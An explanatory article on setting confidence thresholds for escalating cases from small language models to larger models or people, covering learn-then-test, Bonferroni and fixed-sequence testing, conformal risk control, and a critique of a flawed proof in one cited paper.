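# Statistical guarantees for escalation thresholds in language model pipelines

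## What does a guarantee on an escalation threshold promise?

An escalation threshold is a cut-off on a model's confidence. In many automated systems, a cheap language model (a program that reads and produces text) handles every case first, and a stronger model or a person takes over when the cheap model's confidence falls below the cut-off. Statisticians have developed ways to set the cut-off from labelled examples so that, with a stated reliability, errors among the accepted outputs stay under a limit the user chooses. The value of such a guarantee depends on which errors it counts and on what "reliability" means.

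Suppose a company generates replies to its customers automatically and wants each draft checked before it is sent. A small model reads the question and the draft, then gives a verdict (send or don't send) and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is at or above a *threshold*, say 0.9, the pipeline accepts the verdict. Otherwise, it passes the case to a large model with its own threshold and, if that model's confidence is also too low, to a member of the support staff. Passing a case on is *escalation*, and the fixed sequence of models is a *cascade*. When no model is confident enough, the pipeline gives no automatic verdict and leaves the decision to a person, which is *abstention*. *Coverage* is the share of all cases in which the pipeline accepts an automatic verdict. The *base error rate* is the error rate the pipeline would have if it accepted every verdict.

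Real systems look much like this. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how support agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, fall back on human staff when confidence is low. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) presents a sales assistant that passes a pricing decision from a fast model to a slower one and then to the salesperson.

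One obvious way to set the threshold is to run the model on some labelled cases and take the lowest threshold at which the observed error is within the limit. Liu and Du did this with a limit of 10%. On the 574 test decisions that their system settled alone, its choice of whether to commit to a quote was wrong 10.6% of the time, which is well within chance of the limit for a sample of that size. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports a larger miss. A threshold fitted on 200 cases, also for a 10% limit, let through 14% error on fresh cases that were no harder, with a confidence interval of roughly 11% to 17%. Error rates measured on small samples are unreliable, and choosing among many thresholds makes the problem worse, because a threshold that only just meets the limit has often done so by luck. Many current systems are knowingly built with this risk. *Do I Need the Cloud?*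 (2026), which studies handing single steps of a task from a small local model to a large remote one, describes its thresholds as empirical, with no distribution-free guarantee, meaning one that holds whatever distribution the cases follow.

### Three quantities called "the error rate"

Say the pipeline accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of those 10 wrong. Its *accepted error rate* is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Its *accepted errors per query* are 2 out of 100, or 2%. The example comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, who work with the per-query figure because it adds up across the models of a cascade. Coverage links the two:

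accepted errors per query = coverage × accepted error rate

A pipeline can lower its rate of errors per query by accepting fewer answers, even if the answers it still accepts are bad. If it accepts answers to only two queries in a hundred, it meets a 2% limit on errors per query even when both answers are wrong.

The gap between the two is large in practice. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested a system that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Its results before and after tuning look very different depending on the denominator:

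| Wrong and unreviewed cases, as a share of | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| accepted cases | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| all cases | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| all the errors the system would have made | 27.9% | 3.7% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a coverage of about 27% before tuning and 16% after. So part of the fall from 3.8% to 0.5% came from accepting fewer cases. Saka's abstract calls the 0.5% a share of errors, but by the paper's definition it is a share of cases.

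Neither figure counts mistakes made after escalation. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) has a remark titled "Deferral never errs", which is correct as a description of how errors are counted. A model that passes a case on has made no claim, so only acceptance can add to the accepted errors. But the customer still gets an answer from somebody, and if the staff member handles the other 90 queries and gets three wrong, the error rate across all 100 answers is 5%. *READY or Not* (2026) accordingly treats human review as part of the system under evaluation. Measuring the machine alone can also mislead. Gupta and colleagues note that a support team can usually raise customer satisfaction by transferring hard cases or frustrated users to people, but that this reduces automation.

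Most users who specify "at most 5% errors" want to limit the accepted error rate. They plan to use the accepted outputs without checking them again, so they need to know how often those outputs are wrong. Accepted errors per query are more useful to someone with a fixed limit on total harm, such as a number of complaints per thousand customers. The delivered error rate helps users decide whether the whole system is better than the one it replaces.

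### A thousand calibration sets

The user chooses two numbers before setting a threshold. The *target*, α, is the highest error rate the user will tolerate. The *failure probability*, δ, is the allowed chance that the threshold misses the target because the labelled examples were, by chance, unrepresentative. Those examples are the *calibration set*, and the user must keep them separate from any data used to train the model or tune its prompt.

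Now imagine a thousand teams at a thousand identical companies. Each draws its own 500 labelled cases from the same stream of support queries, runs the same procedure and gets its own threshold. Every one of these thresholds has a true error rate, the one its team would see over an endless supply of similar cases. With a *high-probability guarantee* at α = 5% and δ = 10%, one should expect at least 900 of the teams to hold a threshold whose true error rate is 5% or less. The remaining teams, up to about 100, hold one that misses. They cannot tell from their calibration sets that they are the unlucky ones, and δ puts no limit on how far they miss. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, write the condition as

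P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where R is the true error rate of the chosen rule and the probability runs over the draw of the calibration set. They give 10% as a representative value of δ.

An *on-average guarantee* bounds only the mean of R over teams and new cases. One team may run at 3% and another at 7%, and each will stay at its rate because neither draws a second calibration set. Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee of this type.

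*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) calculates the spread between teams for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels and guarantees, on average, that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. (That literature calls this probability "coverage", which is different from the share of cases accepted.) With 1,000 calibration cases and a promise of 90%, the true figure for any one team typically lies between 88% and 92%. By the paper's formula, a little under half of the teams fall short of 90%. A guarantee on the average error rate still limits how many teams can have a high one, because an error rate cannot be negative. If the mean over teams is 5%, at most half of them can be at 10% or above.

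A company that calibrates once and runs the threshold for a year relies on a single calibration sample, so it should want a high-probability guarantee. A vendor that calibrates separately for hundreds of clients, and is responsible for the combined results, may reasonably settle for a guarantee that holds on average.

### What the confidence score has to do

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches accuracy at every level, so that 90% of the verdicts given at confidence 0.9 are right, for example. If confidence were calibrated, the chance of error on each case would be one minus its confidence, and accepting only verdicts at 0.95 and above would hold the accepted error rate to 5% or less without any labels. *UCCI* (2026) proves that, given calibrated error probabilities, a plain threshold is also the cheapest way to reach a required accuracy. The proof assumes that the large model is equally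 accurate whichever queries it receives, which is a strong assumption because it receives the hard ones.

A model's confidence is seldom that dependable, and it varies with the method used to extract it. Liu and Du found that the same model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average when they took it from the probabilities assigned to the answer options, and by 12.5 points when they asked the model to state it as a number. Saka found that passing a model's scores through two textbook formulas for combining evidence raised the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 16 points to about 46.

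The guarantee holds despite all this because the procedure uses confidence only to rank cases. It uses the labels in the calibration set to count the errors above each candidate threshold. Squaring every confidence would change the threshold, but the pipeline would accept exactly the same cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) makes no assumption about the quality of the score, and remarks that an ideal one need only rank cases coherently.

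A bad confidence score lowers coverage. Suppose the base error rate is 15%, the target is 5% and the confidence score is pure noise. Verdicts above any threshold are then wrong 15% of the time, so a valid procedure will (except with probability δ) find no threshold to return. The pipeline escalates everything, and the guarantee holds but is useless. In the Laya experiment, by contrast, escalating by confidence clearly beat escalating the same number of cases at random, so the ranking was informative, but the threshold still missed its target because it included no margin for sampling error.

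### Exchangeability

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. If 99 calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable and are shuffled together, nobody can do better than chance at picking out the new one. Ties aside, the new case is therefore equally likely to hold any rank from first to hundredth on any score, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five worst. On-average proofs use this kind of counting, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) treats at textbook length. The high-probability methods assume slightly more, that the cases are independent draws from one source, which implies exchangeability. *Risk Control*, in the documentation for the MAPIE software library, lists that assumption beside each of these methods.

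The condition doesn't apply to the model's training data, which, as Bates and colleagues point out, can come from a different distribution as long as the calibration data and the later cases share one. For the support company, a random sample of last month's queries is a sensible calibration set if next month's queries will be similar. Using only queries that led to complaints would be a poor choice, and so would using a sample from before the launch of a new product.

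### What the guarantee leaves out

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the error rate over many cases, not to any particular accepted answer. The Laya pipeline, for example, misclassified some security cases with a confidence of 1.0 and accepted those verdicts. No threshold on that score could have caught them without escalating every case. The error rate also counts harmless and serious errors equally, unless the user defines the error to weigh them differently.

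The target does not apply to each subgroup either. Suppose that 1,000 accepted answers include 900 about card deliveries, nine of them wrong, and 100 about debts, 41 of them wrong. The error rate among accepted answers is 5%, but 41% of those about debts are wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example for prediction sets, in which a method that always succeeds for 90% of people and always fails for the other 10% satisfies a 90% guarantee. A user can calibrate separately for groups named in advance if there are enough labels for each. In general, no method can provide a guarantee for every individual input.

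Finally, an "error" is a disagreement with the label. Sun and colleagues score answers against a reference answer, and the support company would score verdicts against what its staff said. If the staff share a misconception, a model that repeats it is counted as right. Gupta and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring a minimum level of agreement among raters before they trust automated judgments, but raters can agree and still be wrong. Labels can also depend on luck. In the LoMASA data, the correct decision depended on the next day's costs, which neither the model nor a salesperson could have known, so a sensible decision was sometimes counted as an error.

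### From Chow's rule to learn-then-test

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of this "reject option" to 1970, the year of Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Chow derived the optimal rejection rule for a system that knows the true probability of each class. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. For example, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets c = 0.2, which gives a cut-off of 0.8. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers a model judge that escalates when unsure, likewise notes that known error costs would determine the threshold directly. But real systems estimate their probabilities,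 and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* demonstrates that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv dropped the costs, which they thought were hard to state in many applications, such as when an autopilot disengages. The user of their method sets a target error rate and a failure probability, and the algorithm searches for a threshold that meets both. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their network had a base error rate of about 6.5%, and the method guaranteed an error rate of 1% while answering 78% of cases. On the larger ImageNet collection, it guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the network's top five guesses in at most 2% of accepted cases, while accepting almost 60% of all cases.

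In 2021, Bates and colleagues extended the guarantee from classification errors to general losses, drawing on "tolerance regions", a statistical idea from the 1940s. Their method requires the error to move in only one direction as the user increases a tuning parameter, such as the threshold. The number of accepted errors per query meets this requirement because raising the threshold can only remove accepted errors. But the error rate among accepted answers can move in either direction. If a threshold of 0.8 accepts 200 answers with 10 wrong, and raising it to 0.9 removes 100 correct answers, the rate rises from 5% to 10%.

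*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The procedure returns no threshold when it cannot certify any candidate. The paper first circulated in 2021 and appeared in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025.

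## How does learn-then-test choose a threshold?

Learn-then-test certifies a threshold only when a true error rate above the target would rarely produce as few errors as were observed. The obvious method instead picks the lowest candidate threshold whose observed error rate is within the target.

### Why the obvious method fails

Suppose the target error rate is 10% and one candidate threshold has a true error rate of 11% on the cases it accepts. If it accepts 300 calibration cases, its observed error rate will be 10% or less about one time in three. Whenever this happens, the search chooses that threshold over the safer, higher ones, so it tends to pick thresholds whose observed error rates are low by chance.

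Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how often the obvious method misses its target. They had three language models judge which of two texts people would prefer, using three datasets, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the human choice. For each of 1,000 random splits of the data, they set a threshold on the calibration part (500 labelled cases for two datasets, 392 for the third) and checked on the rest whether the judge met the target. In seven of the nine combinations of judge and dataset, the method met the target in between 47% and 58% of the splits. The other two success rates were 79% and, for a weak judge that accepted almost nothing, zero.

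With learn-then-test and a failure probability of 10%, the success rate was between 90% and 91% on all three datasets. Those runs used the three judges in sequence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the threshold rule. But one should expect a success rate of about half from a rule that aims for the target with no margin.

A statistical test sets a margin that depends on the number of accepted cases. A fixed margin, such as aiming for 8% to get 10%, would be far too small for a threshold that accepts 50 cases and needlessly large for one that accepts 5,000.

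### Testing one threshold

Angelopoulos and colleagues give each candidate threshold a *null hypothesis*, the claim that a test is designed to refute. Here, the claim is that the accepted error rate at that threshold exceeds α. The procedure treats every threshold's error rate as too high until the labels show otherwise, so a threshold with little evidence either way stays uncertified.

Say the pipeline accepts n calibration cases at some threshold and gets k of them wrong. The test asks how likely it would be to see k errors or fewer if the true rate were exactly α:

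p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k)

Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent cases that each go wrong with probability α. If p is at most δ, the procedure rejects the null hypothesis and certifies the threshold. If a threshold's true error rate is above α, the probability of so few errors is even lower than the formula gives. The chance of certifying any one such threshold is therefore at most δ.

With α and δ both at 10% and 100 accepted cases, a pipeline that is wrong 10% of the time makes five or fewer errors in 5.8% of samples, and six or fewer in 11.7%. Only the first figure is below δ, so certifying the 10% target requires at most five errors, an observed error rate of 5%.

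The same test can take the form of an upper bound on the error rate, named after Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. The bound is the highest true error rate that would still produce k or fewer errors with probability at least δ. A threshold passes when its bound is at or below α. *I-CALM* (2026), which applies the method to language models that state their own confidence, writes the bound as a quantile of the beta distribution:

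U = Beta⁻¹(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k)

If every accepted case is wrong, U is 1. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.9, 6, 95) returns about 0.091, so the bound for five errors in 100 is about 9.1%. For six errors, it is 10.3%. Statisticians call this bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation, which would be unreliable when errors are few. Looser bounds exist but need more labels.

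*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose among fixed options, notes that learn-then-test matches a Bayesian rule with a particular prior. That prior in effect adds one wrong answer to the data before the count begins, so a perfect record on a handful of cases proves little.

### Why the errors are binomial

The binomial formula gives every accepted case the same probability of being wrong, even though a threshold of 0.9 accepts verdicts at both 0.91 and 0.99 confidence, and a verdict at 0.99 is usually less likely to be wrong.

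The proof in *I-CALM* starts by fixing the threshold. The pipeline accepts a case based only on its confidence, without using its label. Since the calibration cases are independent draws from one source, the accepted ones are independent draws from a narrower population, which is all the cases the pipeline would accept at that threshold. The true accepted error rate, R, is the share of that population that is wrong. A random draw from the population is wrong with probability R, whatever mix of confidences the population contains. Given that the pipeline accepted n cases, the number of errors among them therefore follows Bin(n, R).

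The chance of certifying a bad threshold is at most δ even though the accepted count n varies between calibration sets, because the bound holds for each possible value of n.

This argument requires independent cases, but calibration data often contain groups of related ones. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) used a pool with an average of 4.74 answers per problem and found a correlation of 0.45 between errors on the same problem. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the answers to one problem carry about as much information as 1.8 independent answers. A binomial test that treats them all as independent will be overconfident, so the paper also calculates a bound using only one answer per problem. Similarly, a support company whose calibration set contains several messages from the same conversation can sample one message from each conversation.

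The argument also requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the labels. A user who tries many thresholds and keeps the best violates this condition, and the rest of the procedure corrects for this.

### Correcting for many thresholds

If ten bad thresholds each have a 10% chance of passing their own test, the chance that at least one passes can be well above 10%. For this reason, *I-CALM* plots ordinary 95% confidence intervals at each threshold only to describe the data, and warns that their upper ends guarantee nothing once someone has scanned across thresholds to choose one.

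Angelopoulos and colleagues require a procedure whose chance of certifying even one bad threshold, called the family-wise error rate, is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold then meets the target, so the user may choose among them in any way, including by looking at the same data again. Most users will take the one with the highest coverage.

The *Bonferroni correction* is the simplest procedure of this kind. With M candidates, it tests each at δ/M. Each test then has at most a δ/M chance of a mistake, so the chance of any mistake across all M tests is at most δ, however the tests depend on one another. *I-CALM* uses it with 101 candidate thresholds and a δ of 5%, which leaves about 0.05% for each test. At that level, it takes 73 accepted answers with no errors to show that a threshold's error rate is 10% or less, compared with 29 for a single test at 5%.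 *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) applies the same correction to a system that suppresses alarms in intensive care, where an error means suppressing a real alarm.

*Fixed-sequence testing*, which comes from the analysis of clinical trials, tests each candidate at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them. The user orders the candidates before seeing the calibration labels, usually from the highest threshold to the lowest. The procedure tests them in that order, certifies each one that passes, and stops at the first failure.

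The probability of certifying any bad candidate, meaning one whose true error rate exceeds α, is at most δ, even though the procedure may run many tests. The true error rates and the order determine which bad candidate comes first, and the sample affects neither. The procedure can reach a later bad candidate only if the first one passes. Any false certification therefore requires the first bad candidate to pass its test, which has a probability of at most δ. If the list contains no bad candidates, a false certification is impossible.

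The proof uses the order only to identify the first bad candidate, so it doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily as the threshold falls. Jung and colleagues write that the risk of disagreement is nearly monotonic and that this "allows" them to use fixed-sequence testing, but the guarantee doesn't depend on monotonicity. A poor order does reduce *power*, the chance of certifying thresholds that are good. If the true rate is 6% at a threshold of 0.95, 12% at 0.90 and 7% at 0.85, the procedure will probably stop at 0.90 and not test 0.85, so the user loses coverage.

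The sequence argument is also needed to complete the proof in Jung and colleagues' appendix. They show that the exact bound holds with probability 1 − δ at any one fixed threshold, then apply it directly to the threshold their procedure selected. But a bound that holds at each threshold separately may not hold at one chosen from the data. Their theorem is still correct because they choose the threshold by fixed-sequence testing, so the argument about the first bad candidate applies.

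The advantage of fixed-sequence testing over Bonferroni depends on how scarce labelled data is. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two on labelling objects in photographs, with 4,000 calibration images, 1,001 thresholds and a limit of 50% on false labels. Fixed-sequence testing did slightly better, with a median of six labels per image against five for Bonferroni. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* used less data and a stricter target. In 300 trial calibrations, Bonferroni never certified a rule for accepting answers, while fixed-sequence testing did so in only 23 with one testing order and 22 with another. At a still stricter target of 0.5%, no testing order certified a rule.

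Bonferroni is also more cautious than it needs to be. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that its chance of a false certification is typically much smaller than δ, since nearby thresholds accept mostly the same cases and tend to pass or fail together. Fixed-sequence testing brings that chance closer to δ, but with small counts it stays below δ because errors come in whole numbers. In the example with 100 accepted cases, a threshold with a true error rate just above 10% passes about 5.8% of the time, although δ would permit 10%.

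### A worked example

The support company has 500 labelled verdicts and sets both α and δ to 10%. It lists five candidate thresholds from high to low before looking at any labels. The figures below are invented, and the bounds follow from the exact formula.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Exact bound at δ = 10% | Exact bound at δ/5 = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 11.6% |
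| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 18 | 6.9% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| 0.80 | 330 | 32 | 9.7% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 380 | 46 | 12.1% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

Fixed-sequence testing uses the bounds at δ = 10%. The first three are below 10%, so the procedure certifies 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. At 0.80 the bound is 12.1%, so it stops without testing 0.75. The company chooses 0.85, the lowest certified threshold, which accepts 260 of the 500 cases, a coverage of 52%.

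Bonferroni uses the last column, where only the 0.90 threshold passes, giving 40% coverage. The 0.95 threshold has the same 5% observed error rate but fails because that rate is based on half as many cases. Unlike fixed-sequence testing, Bonferroni can still certify a threshold further down after an earlier one fails.

The obvious method would choose 0.80, with a coverage of 66% and an observed error rate of 9.7%. That threshold may be good, but 330 cases are too few to show it. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* calls a target "sample-limited" when the observed rate meets it but the bound doesn't, and "model-limited" when the observed rate exceeds it. More labels could lead to a certificate for 0.80, but they probably wouldn't help at 0.75, where the company would need a better model or a better confidence score.

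Fixed-sequence testing certifies that the error rate at 0.85 is at most 10%. The company can't report the 9.4% in the table as a certified bound, because it is valid only for a threshold fixed in advance. With Bonferroni, all five bounds in the last column hold at once with probability at least 90%, so the company could report the 9.2% for a threshold of 0.90. It could also change its target after seeing the results, which fixed-sequence testing doesn't allow. For a user who hasn't yet decided on a target, this advantage partly makes up for the lower coverage.

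A single label can also change the result of fixed-sequence testing. If one more of the 100 most confident verdicts had been wrong, the counts would be 6 errors in 100, 11 in 200 and 19 in 260. Six errors in 100 fail the test, so the procedure would stop at the first candidate and return no threshold, and the company would have to escalate every case. The other two candidates would pass, but the procedure would never test them. Bonferroni would still certify 0.90.

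### The starting-point trap

The example above shows why the highest threshold may be a poor place to start, and a more extreme start would be certain to fail. Suppose the company had tested 0.999 first. Only eight cases reach that confidence, and the model is right on all eight. The exact upper bound on its error rate is still 25%, because a model that is wrong a quarter of the time would get eight in a row right 10% of the time. The first test fails and the procedure stops, so the company gets no threshold, even though 0.85 could have passed.

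With α and δ both set to 10%, a candidate threshold that accepts fewer than 22 cases cannot pass even if all of them are correct, because 0.9 to the power of 21 is still above 0.1. Jung and colleagues give 0.999 as an example of a first threshold. That can work for a judge that is often this confident, but it isn't a safe default for other confidence scores.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) calibrated small language models that choose among listed options. They tested candidate thresholds from strict to permissive on 400 labelled cases, with a 5% target. In one of six runs, the strictest candidate failed and ended the sequence, although later ones would have passed. The main problem was that no candidate could pass in any order, which happened in four of the other runs. Only one run produced a threshold.

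A company must fix the starting point without looking at the labels it uses for testing. If it looks at the table and starts where the tests begin to pass, the guarantee no longer holds, because the proof requires that the first bad candidate in the order not depend on the sample. A company that saw six errors at 0.95 and decided to start at 0.90 would be selecting for luck again, though less visibly.

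One approach uses only the number of accepted cases, not whether they are right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* skips every threshold that accepts too few cases to pass even with no errors. In a test on photographs with a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 calibration cases. At 25 cases, their test tolerates one error. Starting with the fewest cases that could pass is still risky, because a single error will usually end the sequence, so it makes sense to start at a threshold that accepts several times as many. The company can estimate these counts from a few days of ordinary queries without labeling them, which also keeps the order independent of the calibration set, as the proof assumes.

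The user can also split the labelled data, study one half freely to choose the candidates and their order, and run the tests on the other half. Saeed and colleagues chose their candidates on a separate half but tested them from strict to permissive. They suggest, but didn't try, using that half to find the order most likely to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a split to choose a path through combinations of three settings, which have no natural order. The order can also come from another source. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* tried one order fitted on a different benchmark and others based only on published costs.

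Splitting the labelled cases leaves fewer for testing, which can reduce coverage when labels are few. If the company tested on 250 cases and every count in the table were halved, 0.95 would accept 50 cases with two or three errors, and it would fail the test with either number. A start at 0.90 would pass, with five errors in 100 cases, but the procedure would stop at 0.85, where nine errors in 130 are too many. The company would therefore get 40% coverage instead of 52%, and only if the first half of the labelled cases had led it to start at 0.90. When the candidates lie along a single scale, as they do for one model with one confidence score, it is usually better to use unlabelled queries to choose the starting threshold.

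A user who can't settle on one starting point can use several. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version that divides δ equally among the starting points and runs a separate sequence from each. With starting points at 0.95 and 0.90, the company would test each sequence at 5%. The first would fail, because the probability of five or fewer errors in 100 is 5.8% at the target rate. The second would certify 0.90 and then narrowly fail at 0.85, where the probability is 5.5%. The result is again 40% coverage. The company gives up 12 points of coverage, but it is protected against the single unlucky label at 0.95 that would otherwise have left it with no certified threshold.

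## Can a guarantee that holds on average accept more answers?

In the support company's example, only 9.7% of the verdicts accepted at a threshold of 0.80 were wrong, which is below the 10% target, but learn-then-test rejected the threshold because the sample was too small to rule out luck. An on-average guarantee doesn't have to rule out luck in each calibration set, because lucky and unlucky sets can offset each other, so it can use a smaller margin and accept more answers. A rule of this kind has a short, complete proof for accepted errors per query. That proof fails for the accepted error rate, which most users care about more, and a theorem published in 2026 that states the same guarantee for this rate is wrong as stated.

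### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for any loss that has a maximum and can only fall as the user makes the system more cautious. Accepted errors per query fit this description, with a loss of 1 for each case in which the pipeline accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise. Suppose that k of the n calibration cases are both accepted and wrong at some threshold. The rule takes the lowest threshold at which

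(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For other losses, the total calibration loss replaces k, and the largest possible loss replaces the 1 added to k. If no threshold qualifies, the pipeline accepts no answers.

The added 1 counts the new case as an error. The proof compares this rule with an imaginary one that uses the new case's actual label. The imaginary rule takes the lowest threshold at which accepted errors make up at most a share α of all n + 1 cases. That threshold doesn't depend on which case is new. Since the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being an accepted error at that threshold is at most α. The real threshold is at least as high, because the real rule counts the new case as an error whatever its label. Raising a threshold can't add accepted errors, so the chance at the real threshold is also at most α. Only this last step needs a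 loss that never increases as the threshold rises.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) applies the rule to language models that solve mathematics problems under a hard limit on output length. The confidence score comes from the words and word fragments in the answer that the model rated least likely. With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% target, the rule lets at most 18 wrong answers pass, since (18 + 1)/301 is 6.3% and (19 + 1)/301 is 6.6%. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard problems, the rule cut wrong submissions from 30.3% of all problems to 5.8% with the larger of two models and the tighter length limit.

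In the same run, correct submissions fell from 29.3% of problems to 16.7%, and about a quarter of the answers the system still submitted were wrong. A per-query limit allows this because it does not limit the error rate among submitted answers. When Chen and Li used learn-then-test to limit that rate instead, they obtained a certificate with the same confidence score in only three of 72 attempts on Omni-MATH, all for a 30% target.

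Their results also show that the guarantee holds only on average. Of 36 combinations of model, length limit and target, 28 met the target on the test problems. Some of the eight misses may be due to chance in the test sets, but the guarantee allows individual thresholds to miss anyway. When they redrew the calibration and test sets 2,000 times for the larger model, wrong submissions on Omni-MATH averaged 6.31%, which matches the limit of 19/301.

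For the support company, with 500 labelled verdicts and a 10% target, the rule allows up to 49 accepted errors. The threshold of 0.75 qualifies with 46, although 12.1% of the verdicts it accepts are wrong.

### Why the proof doesn't carry over

To limit the accepted error rate, the company needs a loss that also counts how many verdicts it accepts. One option is to score each accepted verdict as its error (1 or 0) minus α, and each escalated one as 0. With a 10% target, an accepted error then scores +0.9 and an accepted correct verdict −0.1. The expected score is

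P(accepted and wrong) − α × P(accepted)

which is zero or less exactly when the accepted error rate is at most α.

But this score can rise or fall as the company raises the threshold. The total falls by 0.9 when the threshold passes a wrong verdict and rises by 0.1 when it passes a correct one. Lin and Dong make this point in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) and conclude that the theorem behind conformal risk control does not apply directly to the score.

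Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail by almost any amount when the loss can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. Their repair replaces each case's loss at a threshold with the worst loss it would have at that threshold or any higher one. The repaired rule is valid, but here it accepts nothing. A correct verdict has a loss of −0.1 when accepted and 0 at any threshold high enough to escalate it, so its worst loss is always 0 and it can't offset the errors.

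### The linear rule of LEC

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, use the score without any repair. Their rule adds it up over the calibration cases that a threshold accepts and requires

sum of (error − α) over accepted cases ≤ −1

It takes the most permissive threshold that satisfies this. SCOPE, a method for calibrating model judges, uses the same rule, and Wang and colleagues extend it to two models in sequence.

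At a 10% target with 100 accepted cases, LEC's rule allows nine errors, while the exact binomial test at δ = 10% allows five. In the company's table, the threshold of 0.80 has 32 errors in 330 accepted cases. Its sum is 32 − 33 = −1, so it just qualifies, and coverage rises to 66%, from 52% with fixed-sequence testing. The obvious method would have chosen the same threshold, because its rule differs from LEC's by only one error. With 100 accepted cases, a threshold whose true error rate is exactly 10% would pass LEC's condition 45% of the time.

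On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Wang and colleagues compared their rule with one based on the exact binomial bound. They used 8,000 questions, half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged over 500 random splits. The table shows the share of a model's correct answers that each method accepted, for five of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Exact bound, 5% target | LEC, 5% target | Exact bound, 10% target | LEC, 10% target |
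|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.8% | 27.1% | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1% | 48.9% | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.4% | 71.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | none | none | 56.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.4% | 75.4% | 94.0% | 96.1% |

The gains were largest, at nearly ten percentage points, at strict targets that the model could still meet. At targets of 20% or more, both methods accepted nearly every answer. The average error rate stayed within the target. For example, for Qwen2.5-3B at the 10% target, it was 9.87% with LEC and 8.78% with the exact bound. With an average so close to the target, LEC probably exceeded it on a substantial share of individual splits.

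### A test with useless confidence

Wang and colleagues state a stronger result than a good average on TriviaQA. By their theorem, an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most α for any exchangeable data. This probability is over the draw of both the calibration set and the new case.

Suppose that the confidence score is pure noise, the base error rate is 20% and the target is 10%. If the ten most confident calibration answers are all right, their sum is −1 and the rule returns a threshold that accepts answers. This happens in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of calibration sets. In some other sets, a run of correct answers makes up for an early error and the sum reaches −1 further down the ranking. This brings the total to about 16% when the calibration set is large. Since the confidence score is noise, the answers accepted by these thresholds are wrong 20% of the time. In the remaining sets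 the rule accepts nothing, so the overall probability that an accepted answer is wrong is still 20%, twice what the theorem allows.

The error is in the paper's proof, in Appendix A.1, which sets the new case's expected score equal to the average expected score over all n + 1 cases because the cases are exchangeable. That would be correct for a threshold fixed in advance. But the rule chooses its threshold using the calibration cases, which lowers their scores at that threshold without doing the same for the new case. In the noise example, the calibration scores add up to −1 or less whenever the rule accepts anything, while the new case's expected score is positive. Conformal risk control has the same asymmetry and handles it with the imaginary threshold and a loss that moves in only one direction. The appendix cites that argument, but its loss lacks this property and no other step replaces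 it, so the proof doesn't cover a threshold chosen from the data.

No rule that ever accepts answers can meet the theorem's guarantee for all possible data. If a rule accepts answers after seeing some set of calibration labels, it will occasionally see the same labels when confidence is noise, and the answers it then accepts will be wrong at the base error rate. Learn-then-test can fail in the same way, but its guarantee explicitly allows for this through δ.

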